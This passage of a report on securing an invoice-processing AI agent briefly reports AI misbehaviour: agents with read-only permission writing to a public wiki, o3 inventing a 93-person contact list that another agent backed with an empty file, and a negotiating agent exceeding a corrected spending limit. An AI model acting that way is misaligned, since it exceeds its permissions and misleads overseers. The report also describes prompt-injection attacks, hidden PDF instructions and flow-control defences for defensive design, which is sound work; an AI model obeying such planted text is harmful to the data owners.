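Asking users to approve larger decisions may also help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. People evidently read plans more closely, but many of those rejections may have been unrelated to danger, since people also reject a plan when they want the work done another way.

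A third option is to have software do the routine checking. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with the check turned on. The programmer Simon Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, called these "big claims". The test provides little evidence about the check itself, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes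 to live systems.

Writing rules in advance helps only if the rules decide whether an action is allowed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants set their own rules for what an agent could do. Only 26 of their 140 rules made that decision, and the other 114 told the agent to ask. In that group, 148 actions that exceeded the task went ahead, and the participants had personally approved 133 of them. A flat ban on using private data would have stopped every excessive use without blocking any necessary one. Bans would have worked less well for three other kinds of action, where the same rule covered both necessary and excessive acts.

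This is a good reason to keep changes to bank details in the invoice agent's "never" column, even if a clerk is available to ask. For payments that do reach a clerk, the customer can copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally putting a false invoice in the queue to see who releases it. The accounting system should recognise the false invoice and refuse to pay it.

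## How can an agent be kept from misusing or leaking sensitive data?

Requiring approval for payments doesn't protect the information that the invoice agent reads. The agent can leak a supplier's bank details or a competitor's prices without moving any money. By the time a clerk sees the payment draft, two other companies may have copies of the invoice.

### Where the copies go

Colon points out that prompts, retrieved passages and tool results can all carry sensitive information. So can embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning and let software search by meaning rather than by exact words. If the publisher hosts the agent, the furniture invoice could leave all these copies behind:

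| Copy | What it contains | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool results | The email, PDF and purchase order, as the customer's systems returned them | The publisher |
| Prompt | The invoice and order, with the publisher's instructions | The publisher, then the model provider |
| Retrieved passages | The emails about the price rise, and anything else the search returned | The publisher, then the model provider |
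| Search index | Embeddings, and usually the passages they represent | The publisher, if it builds its own index of the mailbox |
| Memory | Notes for later tasks, such as the new £90 price | The publisher |
| Logs | Often the full text of prompts, replies and tool calls | The publisher, and any monitoring company it uses |
| Provider's records | Prompts and replies, for as long as the provider's terms allow | The model provider |

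The original email stays in the customer's tenant, but deleting it there doesn't delete copies held elsewhere. The mailbox search also shares more data than the agent needs. If it returns ten messages and only two concern the chairs, the publisher now has eight unrelated emails.

### Why permission to read isn't enough

Companies normally protect data by limiting who can open it, but those limits are often loose to begin with. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that employees who use Microsoft 365 Copilot can turn out to have permission to see a lot of data.

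Tighter permissions would help, but the invoice agent needs to read purchase orders to do its job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that either allows or denies access to a resource. Once the agent can read a purchase order, the gate doesn't control where the prices go. Hidden text in a supplier's PDF can still make the agent a confused deputy, tricking it into emailing out the prices, because the agent has permission both to read the order and to send email. EchoLeak worked this way. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, describes a later flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click.

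Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions, but not perfect. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test by the security company Gray Swan in which all 13 leading models obeyed planted text at least some of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. Even the lowest rate is a problem for an agent that accepts email from anyone. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 emails works is:

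1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Relying on the model to refuse every time is a weak way to protect bank details, even though a real attacker may be less skilled than Gray Swan's and a company might notice 200 strange invoices.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison's rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta", is that an agent is dangerous if it can access private data, reads untrusted content and has a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection.

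Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes, so it also covers an attack that makes the agent pay the wrong account.

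The invoice agent has all three properties. Accepting email only from known suppliers would weaken property A, but a known supplier can be dishonest, or an intruder can take over its mailbox. Without property B, the agent couldn't see the purchase orders. Property C is the easiest to restrict. The customer can remove the agent's permission to send email and have a clerk check every draft, or split the agent into a reading half and a writing half, as described earlier.

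An agent can leak data through channels that are easy to overlook. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) treats even a request to read a web page as sending data, because the address can contain a secret and the website's owner can record it. The paper cites a case in which OpenAI agents with permission only to read the web wrote to a public wiki. The invoice agent could also leak data through the payment reference, since the supplier sees it on a bank statement.

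Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule is poorly suited to background work. The company reports no measurements. The rule helps people recognise a risky design quickly, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of private data or between harmless and harmful emails.

### Following the data

Information-flow control makes that distinction by tracking where data came from and who may see it. Dorothy Denning set out the underlying mathematics in 1976. Each piece of data carries a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers, and an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have written it.

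Suppose a law firm bills the customer £18,000 for advice on a secret takeover.

1. **Label the data.** The customer allows the finance director, the company's lawyer and the law firm to read the invoice. The purchase order has a slightly different list: the finance director, the company's lawyer and an accounts clerk. The invoice is untrusted because it came from outside. The order is trusted because the customer's staff wrote it.
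2. **Carry the labels forward.** The agent reads both documents and writes a summary. Since the summary might reveal either one, only people on both lists may read it:

   {director, lawyer, law firm} ∩ {director, lawyer, clerk} = {director, lawyer}

The summary is also untrusted, because one of its sources was. Before the agent sends it, the software checks the recipient against a list of allowed recipients. The agent may email the summary to the finance director, but the software blocks a copy to the clerk. If hidden text in the PDF contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address, the software blocks that too, because the address isn't on the list.

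The software compares a recipient with a list. Clever wording in the PDF can't change the result, so the software doesn't have to recognise the hidden text as an attack.

The integrity label can block a payment as well. A typical rule lets an agent take an important action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. After the model has read the invoice, everything it proposes counts as untrusted, so the software would stop it from drafting the £18,000 payment. Simple flow control would therefore make the invoice agent safe but unable to do its job. Researchers have spent much of the past two years trying to solve this problem.

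### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) uses two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call.

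For the invoice agent, the program might fetch an invoice, have the second model extract the order number and total, fetch the order, and draft a payment if the totals match. Text in the PDF could make the second model report a false total, but it couldn't add a step that emails the order to someone, because the program is already written by then. However, the program also has to anticipate surprises such as the £200 difference on the chairs, because the first model can't read the invoice and then decide to look for an email about prices.

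*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. FIDES stores untrusted text under a name, so that the planning model can pass the text along without reading it. The planning model can also have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no leaves an attacker little room for instructions. If the planning model needs the full text, it can read it, but FIDES then restricts what the model may do next.

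Both teams tested their designs on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o and no flow checks, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. None succeeded with the checks on. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reimplemented the FIDES rules in another system, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded. In *SecureClaw*'s (2026) test of CaMeL, none of the 629 attacks worked.

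A perfect score on AgentDojo is weaker evidence that a defense works than it used to be. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) found that four recent models resisted all 105 of its Slack attacks without any flow checks. They therefore simulated a worst case in which the model always obeys the attacker's planted text. Up to 42% of those attacks then succeeded without flow rules, depending on the model, but none of 735 attacks per model succeeded with the rules on. In the newest test, Kim and colleagues gave a simulated attacker full control of GPT-6.2 Sol's output once planted text had reached it. All 51 attacks worked in a permissive setup, but none of 40 worked against FLOWSH, which tracks labels through the files and network connections an agent uses.

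These results are strong against theft and hijacking, but they leave out two dangers. One is that an invoice can be false without containing any instruction to the model. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested the agent RANDORI on the banking tasks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. The researchers consider this a limit of flow control in general, since CaMeL failed in the same way. The invoice agent's protection against a false invoice is that each invoice must match a purchase order and a bank account already on file.

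The publisher itself could also misuse or leak the data. Costa and colleagues assume that the model and the agent's setup are trustworthy and that no attacker can see the prompts. Their design stops a supplier from stealing data through the agent, but it doesn't stop an intruder from reading the data in the publisher's logs.

### What strict rules cost

The usual objection to flow control is that it stops useful work, and the measurements support it:

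| Design and model | Tasks | Completed without flow checks | Completed with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | AgentDojo banking | 98.8% (ordinary agent) | 52.5% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo banking | 66.7% (same design, checks off) | 37.5% |
| ELBA, the system built by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | AgentDojo Slack, under simulated attack | 71.2% (same design, checks off) | 47.8% |
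| FLOWSH, GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 office tasks, with nobody to approve exceptions | 94.1% (permissive setup) | 58.8% |

The tests differ too much to rank the designs. The CaMeL figures come from Garby and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own system. *SecureClaw*, which also presents a rival system, reports an even lower result for CaMeL, 29 of 97 tasks across all of AgentDojo. AgentDojo also has faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case in which the planted text overwrites the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent could finish the task.

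Many of the blocked tasks closely resemble invoice processing. Costa and colleagues explain that banking tasks often require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file blocks the payment. In the FLOWSH tests, the agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that mixed untrusted with confidential data. The invoice agent regularly handles that mixture.

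Letting a person approve exceptions recovers much of the loss. With approvals, FLOWSH completed 21 of those 27 runs and 88.2% of all its office tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that allowing approvals makes the comparison fairer, because companies already make agents ask before important actions. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that always asked needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19. The paper's own design, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

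PRUDENTIA can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user vouches for the email once rather than approving ten tool calls. This saves time, but the user needs to see everything the model will read, including white text on a white background.

These results also depend on people approving the right things. Kim and colleagues simulated an ideal approver who refused every attack, but Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. FLOWSH needed about 2.5 approvals for each completed task that mixed untrusted and confidential data. At that rate, 200 invoices a day would produce about 500 requests, more than anyone would read carefully. FLOWSH also took 17% to 34% longer than the permissive setup and processed up to 55% more text.

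The invoice agent probably doesn't need to lose this much capability, because it does only one job. The publisher can decide in advance which few values may pass from the invoice to the payment draft: an order number, an amount and a supplier already on file. RANDORI does something similar by letting its planner mark selected data as trusted before the planner sees any data. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, but it enforced only some of CaMeL's rules, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

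### Labels and data-loss rules in commercial products

Most customers can't buy FIDES or CaMeL as a finished product, but many already have sensitivity labels. In Purview, Microsoft's data-protection product, a label such as "Confidential" marks a file or an email. A data-loss prevention rule then determines how a service handles items with that label.

Labeling data as confidential may not by itself stop an agent from using it. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a library can be marked "Highly Confidential" without any rule that makes Copilot act on the label. Even with such a rule, citations and titles can still reveal information, as when a file named "Takeover offer, final" discloses a possible takeover to people who never open it.

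A rule can also fail. In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails that a rule should have excluded. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a coding error let Copilot use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft confirmed the bug (Underhill, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, 2026) and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Customers had set the rule correctly and could have found the fault only by testing the rule. Office365ITPros notes that Microsoft could, it seems, have easily tested the Sent Items folder.

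Microsoft has since brought its products somewhat closer to the research designs. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that files Copilot creates now inherit the highest label in the data it used. This carries labels forward, which is the second step of flow control, but it doesn't stop Copilot from reading the source files. *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (Windows Forum, 2026) describes a stricter setting that keeps labelled files away from every content-analysis feature in supported versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

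Unlabelled sensitive files remain a gap in data protection. Microsoft plans a control that would keep them out of its Cowork assistant's answers, with release estimated for January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

Administrators can also stop Copilot from using external emails as source material. This setting addresses untrusted content rather than secrets, and it is off by default (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). An equivalent setting for the invoice agent would block nearly every invoice.

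### Protecting the publisher's copies

Labels in the customer's tenant do little to protect copies of the data in the publisher's tenant. The safety of those copies depends on how the publisher separates, encrypts and deletes its customers' data.

A publisher with 40 customers could keep all their emails in one search index and filter each search by customer. If a programmer forgets the filter once, customer A's agent can retrieve customer B's prices, the same kind of mistake Asana made. A separate index for each customer costs more but doesn't depend on that filter. Memory, stored replies and logs need the same separation. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting a separate agent for each customer with access only to that customer's data, so that an error by the model can't leak other customers' data.

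With customer-held keys, the publisher encrypts its stored copies under a key that the customer controls. If the customer withdraws the key, the publisher can no longer read those copies. But the publisher's software has to decrypt an invoice before the agent can match it to an order, and an intruder inside that running software may read it too. The key also doesn't protect text that the publisher has already sent to the model provider.

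Retention limits reduce how much data can be stolen. At 200 invoices a day, a publisher that keeps prompts for 30 days holds 6,000 invoices, while one that keeps them for a year holds 73,000. Colon tells publishers to have a strategy for retention and deletion but doesn't suggest a period. Deletion has to cover the index, the memory, the logs and the provider's records. But short retention leaves less evidence for investigating a problem.

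### Whether labels survive the move

The takeover invoice may have a "Confidential" label in the customer's mailbox. When the publisher's software extracts the text and puts it in a prompt, the prompt won't include the label unless the publisher has written code to read it and pass it on. The Copilot rules don't cover an outside agent that reads mail with its own token. A label that encrypts the file gives more protection, because the publisher can't open the file without permission, but text extracted with permission is as unprotected as any other.

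Research systems can also lose labels when data passes from one system to another. FLOWSH stores labels with files, so they last between sessions on the same computer, but it labels data that arrives over the network by the site it came from, whatever label the data had there. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that untrusted text can lose its label even between two CaMeL agents, when one includes it in a written request to the other.

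CaMeL, FIDES and FLOWSH have been tested only inside a single system, so whether labels could work between a publisher and its customers is a matter of engineering judgement. Labelling data by origin is a realistic start. The publisher can mark everything from customer A's tenant as untrusted and readable only by customer A, and carry that mark into the index, the memory and the logs. This would catch a leak to customer B or a supplier, but it wouldn't stop customer A's own clerks from seeing the takeover invoice.

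A customer can check part of this before going live by sending the agent a labelled test invoice that contains an invented project name, then asking the publisher to search for that name everywhere it stores data. If the name turns up without its label, the customer knows that its own rules don't apply outside its tenant.

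## What changes when the agent passes work to another company's agent?

Until now, the invoice agent has dealt with the furniture supplier only by reading its emails. Suppose the supplier now has its own agent to handle billing questions. The supplier's next invoice charges £3,960 for 44 chairs at £90 each, but the customer ordered and received 40, so the bill should be £3,600. The invoice agent asks the supplier's agent to correct the mistake instead of leaving it for a clerk.

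### One correction, step by step

The supplier issues its bills through an outside invoicing service, which wants to see the customer's delivery note before it replaces an invoice.

| Step | Authority that passes | Instructions | Data that passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer to invoice agent | Read the mailbox, orders and delivery notes; ask suppliers for corrections | Check every invoice against its order | The invoice, the order and the delivery note |
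| Invoice agent to supplier's agent | Read one delivery note until 5 p.m. | Correct this invoice to 40 chairs | The invoice number, the order number and the quantity |
| Supplier's agent to invoicing service | The supplier's right to replace its own invoices; permission to read the delivery note once | Cancel the old invoice and issue a new one | The customer's name and address, and the corrected quantity |
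| Invoicing service to customer's system | The permission to read the note | Fetch the delivery note | The delivery note, on its way out |
| New invoice back to the invoice agent | None | None, unless someone has planted some | An invoice for £3,600 |

The correction needs permission from both companies, because only the supplier can let someone replace its invoices and only the customer can let someone read its delivery notes. The invoice agent must not share its own token with the supplier's agent, which would let the supplier read its competitors' prices in the mailbox.

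By the fourth step, a company the customer may never have heard of is reading a record in the customer's tenant. If the supplier bought its agent from a publisher, that publisher's servers would handle the messages too.

### Where the case fits in the Gradient Institute's framework

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) classifies such arrangements by the minimum shared governance that any two interacting agents can rely on. Researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government.

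Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, each organisation governs only its own agents but accepts shared rules, which the organisations write together or take from a mediator such as an online marketplace. In open environments, agents interact without a common authority, so each company has to assume that the other's agent may be hostile.

The original arrangement, with a publisher and a customer but no supplier's agent, fits this scheme badly. In a footnote, Reid and colleagues treat a vendor and its customer as "jointly deploying one agent" and place them under singular governance. They are right that there is only one agent, but singular governance also assumes that one organisation can inspect and control the whole system. The invoice agent's customer can't inspect the publisher's prompts or delay its updates.

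The chapter on federated governance describes the customer's position better. It covers companies that can't see into each other's systems and can't undo an action once it has taken effect on the other side. Reid and colleagues mainly study failures between agents, so one agent spread over two tenants falls outside their focus. A customer using the framework should read both chapters and shouldn't assume it can apply the singular-governance controls by itself.

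Adding the supplier's agent makes the case federated if the supply contract sets rules for both agents, and an open environment if it doesn't. Reid and colleagues say a company enters either kind of environment by choosing to operate in it, but warn that a system built to deal with human suppliers changes when a supplier starts using an agent. The invoice agent accepts email from anyone, so it may already be corresponding with other agents without the customer having chosen this.

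### What can fail, and who can act

The federated failures below are relevant to a single disputed invoice. Those that concern whole markets, such as pricing agents settling on high prices without any agreement, matter little here. The examples are specific to the invoice agent, and the controls come from Reid and colleagues.

| Failure | In the invoice case | What a company can do alone | What needs shared rules or systems |
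| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different meanings | "Cancelled" means "nothing owed" to one agent and "replacement coming" to the other | Send fixed fields instead of free text | Agreed definitions and a common message format |
| Spreading prompt injection | Planted text in one supplier's reply travels on to other suppliers' agents | Filter messages and keep permissions small | Joint attack tests; tags that record where text came from |
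| Deceptive bargaining | The supplier's agent insists that 44 chairs arrived | Have a person approve large or irreversible commitments | Standards of conduct and a way to settle disputes |
| Leaving the agreed channel | The supplier's agent sends a link and proposes to continue there | Allow connections only to listed services | None listed |
| Unauthorised deals | The invoice agent agrees to keep and pay for four extra chairs | Have a person review purchases | Confirmation of terms by both agents; a cooling-off period |
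| Data that loses its conditions | The delivery note reaches the invoicing service without its confidentiality terms | Keep each counterpart's data separate; use placeholders for real values | A joint map of the data that crosses between companies |
| No test of the whole | Each company tests only its own agent | Test against simulated counterparts | Joint tests in a shared environment |

The companies' records may also fail to join up, which makes it hard to find out afterwards which agent caused a mistake.

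The controls that "a company can do alone" are split here between the publisher and the customer. The publisher has to build the filters and fixed fields, and the customer decides which suppliers' agents to deal with and which commitments need a clerk. The supplier can't tell from outside whether either has done its part.

Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes an unauthorised deal while buying server hardware. Its owner mistakenly sets a limit of $20,000 and corrects it to $10,000 partway through the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Inside one company, someone could cancel the order, but here the seller has a binding agreement and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

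Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an agent left the agreed channel. The security company Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, add a new chat connection. The agent then received messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram.

The paper presents these controls as options and doesn't recommend a particular set. It also leaves two problems open. Microsoft, Amazon and Google may adopt identity systems that don't work together, and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. Companies also lack an established place to enter their agents into a joint test and share the results, although several groups are working on one.

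### Narrowing authority at each step

The usual proposal for passing on authority is that each agent may hand over only part of what it has. Engineers call this attenuation. For the delivery note:

{read all delivery notes} ⊇ {read this note until 5 p.m.} ⊇ {read this note once, before 5 p.m.}

The symbol ⊇ means that the set on the left contains everything in the set on the right. The invoice agent holds the first permission, the supplier's agent the second and the invoicing service the third.

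The customer's system has never dealt with the invoicing service, so it has to verify how the service got its permission. In the design in *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent that passes on authority signs the new permission. The customer's system would then work backwards:

1. It checks the supplier's agent's signature on the invoicing service's permission, confirms that the permission is no wider than the one it came from, and confirms that nobody has revoked it.
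2. It makes the same three checks on the permission that the invoice agent gave to the supplier's agent.
3. It checks that the customer's own policy service signed the invoice agent's original permission.

A failure at any step invalidates the whole chain, and the system never relies on an earlier successful check. The customer can also set rules for which types of agent may pass authority to which, and how many times it can be passed on. A limit of two handovers would stop the invoicing service from passing the delivery note permission to anyone else.

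Narrowing each permission doesn't limit their total. BIAN's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A)*, a guide for banks, gives the example of an agent with a $500,000 limit that lets another agent approve payments of up to $50,000. If it did that for 11 agents, and each made one payment at its limit, every permission would be narrower than the original, but together they would exceed it:

11 × $50,000 = $550,000

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a remedy in which, before each transaction, a central record reserves the amount against the overall limit and issues a single-use credential. The IETF draft *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026) would similarly limit the authority of both a group of agents and each member.

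*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares ways of recording a handover. In the simpler designs, only the supplier receiving the work signs the record, so a thief with its key could forge one showing that the publisher had given the supplier a task. If both companies must sign, the thief would need both keys.

The cryptography seems practical. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) built signed permissions of this kind and made 600 attempts to defeat them, all of which the system rejected. Verifying a chain of five handovers took less than a millisecond. The attacks did not test whether agents used their permissions sensibly.

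### What the Agent2Agent protocol provides

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other and exchange tasks, while MCP mostly connects agents to tools. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced the project's move to the Agentic AI Foundation. Adoption is still limited. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reported in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it.

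An agent that supports A2A can publish an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, its address and the credentials it requires. The publisher's software would read the supplier's card and open a task with the supplier's agent.

A2A also lets an agent pause a task when it lacks authority. If the invoicing service also used A2A and lacked permission to read the delivery note, it would pause its task. The supplier's agent could then pause its own task and pass the request for permission to the invoice agent, which could do the same and pass it to a clerk at the customer.

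A2A doesn't define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the clerk's approval, according to the specification as quoted in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) by AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents. The companies have to agree on whether a "yes" covers one document or ten, and for how long. By default, software can't treat the approval as covering later messages in the same task.

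A2A requests also have no standard field that names the operation. The invoice agent would send a sentence such as "Please correct this invoice to 40 chairs", and the supplier's agent would have to work out which of its tools to use. A gateway that blocks `cancel_invoice` by name therefore has no operation name to match. AGNTCY suggests an optional field in which the sender declares the operation. The receiver should use the declaration only to restrict what the request can do, since a dishonest sender could otherwise claim powers it doesn't have.

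There is no standard place for the identity of the person behind a request either. The data company Eon had this problem when it moved some of its agents onto separate systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Without that identity, the remote agent answers as a general service account and can't apply the user's access limits. Eon put the user's name in a field meant for grouping messages, which worked because Eon controlled both ends. A publisher and a supplier would have to agree on such a workaround, and the supplier would need a reason to trust that the name was correct.

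Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol has an optional field for the tenant, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that this field only routes the request and doesn't prove that the sender may act for that tenant. The supplier's agent needs separate proof of the sender's authority, or the confused deputy problem returns.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

The supplier can sign its Agent Card. AG2's *card signing* explains that the signature ties the card's contents to a key that the card's reader already trusts, so the publisher's software can detect tampering. The publisher first has to get the right key, perhaps through the supply contract. The signature shows only that the supplier published the card, so the description of what the agent does is still the supplier's own claim.

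An agent with a signed permission can still misbehave, because prompt injection can change its behaviour after the permission is checked. Suppose hidden text in another company's PDF makes the invoice agent ask the furniture supplier's agent to send the next delivery to a different address. If the customer has let the invoice agent arrange deliveries, every signature is genuine and both agents act within their permissions, even though nobody at the customer wanted the change.

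*SentinelAgent* (2026) tries to close this gap by attaching the user's stated intention to each permission, in a chain that must start with a person. This suits a clerk who asks for one specific correction, but it suits the invoice agent's usual work less well, because most tasks start with an outsider's email and no user has stated an intention. AGNTCY is also sceptical about enforcing objectives written in ordinary prose. It would show the objective to the person approving the request, but let software enforce only the named action, the resource and the task.

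The customer therefore still has to check the corrected invoice against its own records, now including the delivery note, whoever signed it.

The customer can also find out more about the company behind the agent. FSI-CopilotGov's *Control 2.17*, guidance for American financial firms that use Microsoft's agents across tenants, recommends keeping a register of every outside tenant, with a responsible employee and the kinds of data involved listed for each. It also recommends having the other company sign a statement saying who wrote the agent and what data it uses. For the most strictly regulated work, the other company would have to renew the statement every quarter or lose access. The guidance reports no results, and a dishonest company could sign a false statement, but the customer could at least hold the company to what it signed.

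### How much of this has been tried

The case for these controls rests mainly on analysis and on Reid and colleagues' consultations with companies, including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms. Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. When companies combined agents in services for outsiders, one agent typically handed the whole request to another, and often only one was active at a time. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people negotiate for the suppliers.

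Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, an experiment in which agents running on models from several developers share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

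This is one incident with models from 2025, but it shows how a false claim can gain credibility as agents pass it on. One organisation ran the whole experiment, and the agents were working towards the same goal. AI Village didn't test agents with opposing interests, whereas the furniture supplier gains £360 if its agent persuades the invoice agent that 44 chairs arrived.

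## Who can see what the agent does after deployment?

Suppose six weeks after the clerk released the £3,600 for the chairs, the customer's finance director asks why the company paid £200 more than the purchase order. The clerk has left, and nobody remembers the email about the price rise. Someone has to reconstruct what happened from records split between the two companies.

### Two records of one invoice

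If both companies have set up their logging well, they might hold these records:

| Step | Publisher's record | Customer's record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get access | A request for a token | A sign-in by the agent's account |
| Read the invoice | The full text of the email and PDF | The agent's account opened a message |
| Choose the next step | The prompt, the model version and the reply | Nothing |
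| Check the order | The tool call and the order it returned | The agent's account read the order |
| Search for earlier emails | The search words and the messages the model relied on | A search, and the messages opened |
| Draft the payment | The request and the confirmation | A new draft for £3,600, with the agent as author |
| Release the payment | Usually nothing | The clerk's name, the time and the bank's confirmation |

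The customer can see that the agent read an order for £3,400 and drafted a payment of £3,600, and that a clerk released the payment. Only the publisher can see the step in which the model found the buyer's acceptance of the new price and changed the total. But the publisher may not know that anyone released the payment.

A shared task identifier links the publisher's and the customer's records. When an invoice arrives, the publisher's software generates a random number and attaches it to every model call and tool call for that invoice. If the customer's systems store the same number with their own entries, a search for it returns the invoice's whole history in order, which is called a trace.

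Without the number, an investigator has to match entries by time. Say the agent handles the day's 200 invoices between nine and ten in the morning, and each takes five minutes:

200 ÷ 60 × 5 ≈ 17 invoices in progress at any moment

An email that the agent opened at 9:14 could belong to any of about 17 invoices. Payment drafts are easier to match to an invoice because they name a supplier and an amount. The entries that stay ambiguous are mostly records of what the agent read, which are the ones that matter after a leak.

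The number also helps to detect stolen tokens. In the Drift case, the attacker used stolen tokens without going through Drift's agent. If the customer's log shows 4,000 messages opened under the agent's account and the publisher has tasks for only 900 of them, something else was probably using the token. Neither company could notice this from its own log alone. An intruder who controls the publisher's systems could invent matching tasks, so agreement between the logs doesn't rule out an intrusion.

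Many business systems have no field for another company's task number. The publisher can partly solve this by storing the reference number that the mail or accounting service returns for each request, then giving the customer a list that matches those numbers to tasks.

### Why each company sees only part

The publisher's instructions to the model are part of what it sells. Colon writes that customers deserve to understand an agent's intended use and limits, but that publishers needn't expose proprietary prompts or internal logic. So the finance director may get the publisher's summary of what the agent did instead of the trace.

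Privacy is another obstacle to sharing an agent's activity logs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning by Pratt and Tanjaya that these logs may contain personal data, which a company can't legally share without consent. For example, a buyer's email about chair prices might also mention a colleague's illness, and that email would then be in the publisher's logs. Promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

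Some logs identify the user but leave out the agent. When the agent works on a clerk's behalf, Microsoft Entra's token identifies both, but an older accounting system may store only the clerk's name. If that system's log shows the clerk opening 600 records in ten minutes, software almost certainly opened them, but the log doesn't identify which software. Rao and colleagues describe agent identifiers as not yet standard or mature.

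Employees may also paste company data into an AI service through a personal account, in which case neither the customer nor its approved publisher has a record of it. One participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report described the difficulty as "not knowing who's using what systems where".

### What the model provider keeps

The prompts and replies pass through the model provider, which checks them for abuse under its own terms. In those terms, "customer" means whoever holds the account with the provider. For a hosted invoice agent, that is the publisher, so the table uses this report's names for the parties. The table draws on terms from OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS, and on Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

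| Arrangement | What stays after the reply | Who can detect misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, default | Prompts and replies, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | No prompts or replies, with narrow exceptions | OpenAI's software, one exchange at a time |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted records in the publisher's storage | OpenAI's software, across exchanges; the publisher gets the full alert |
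| Anthropic, most models | Prompts and replies, normally for up to 30 days | Anthropic |
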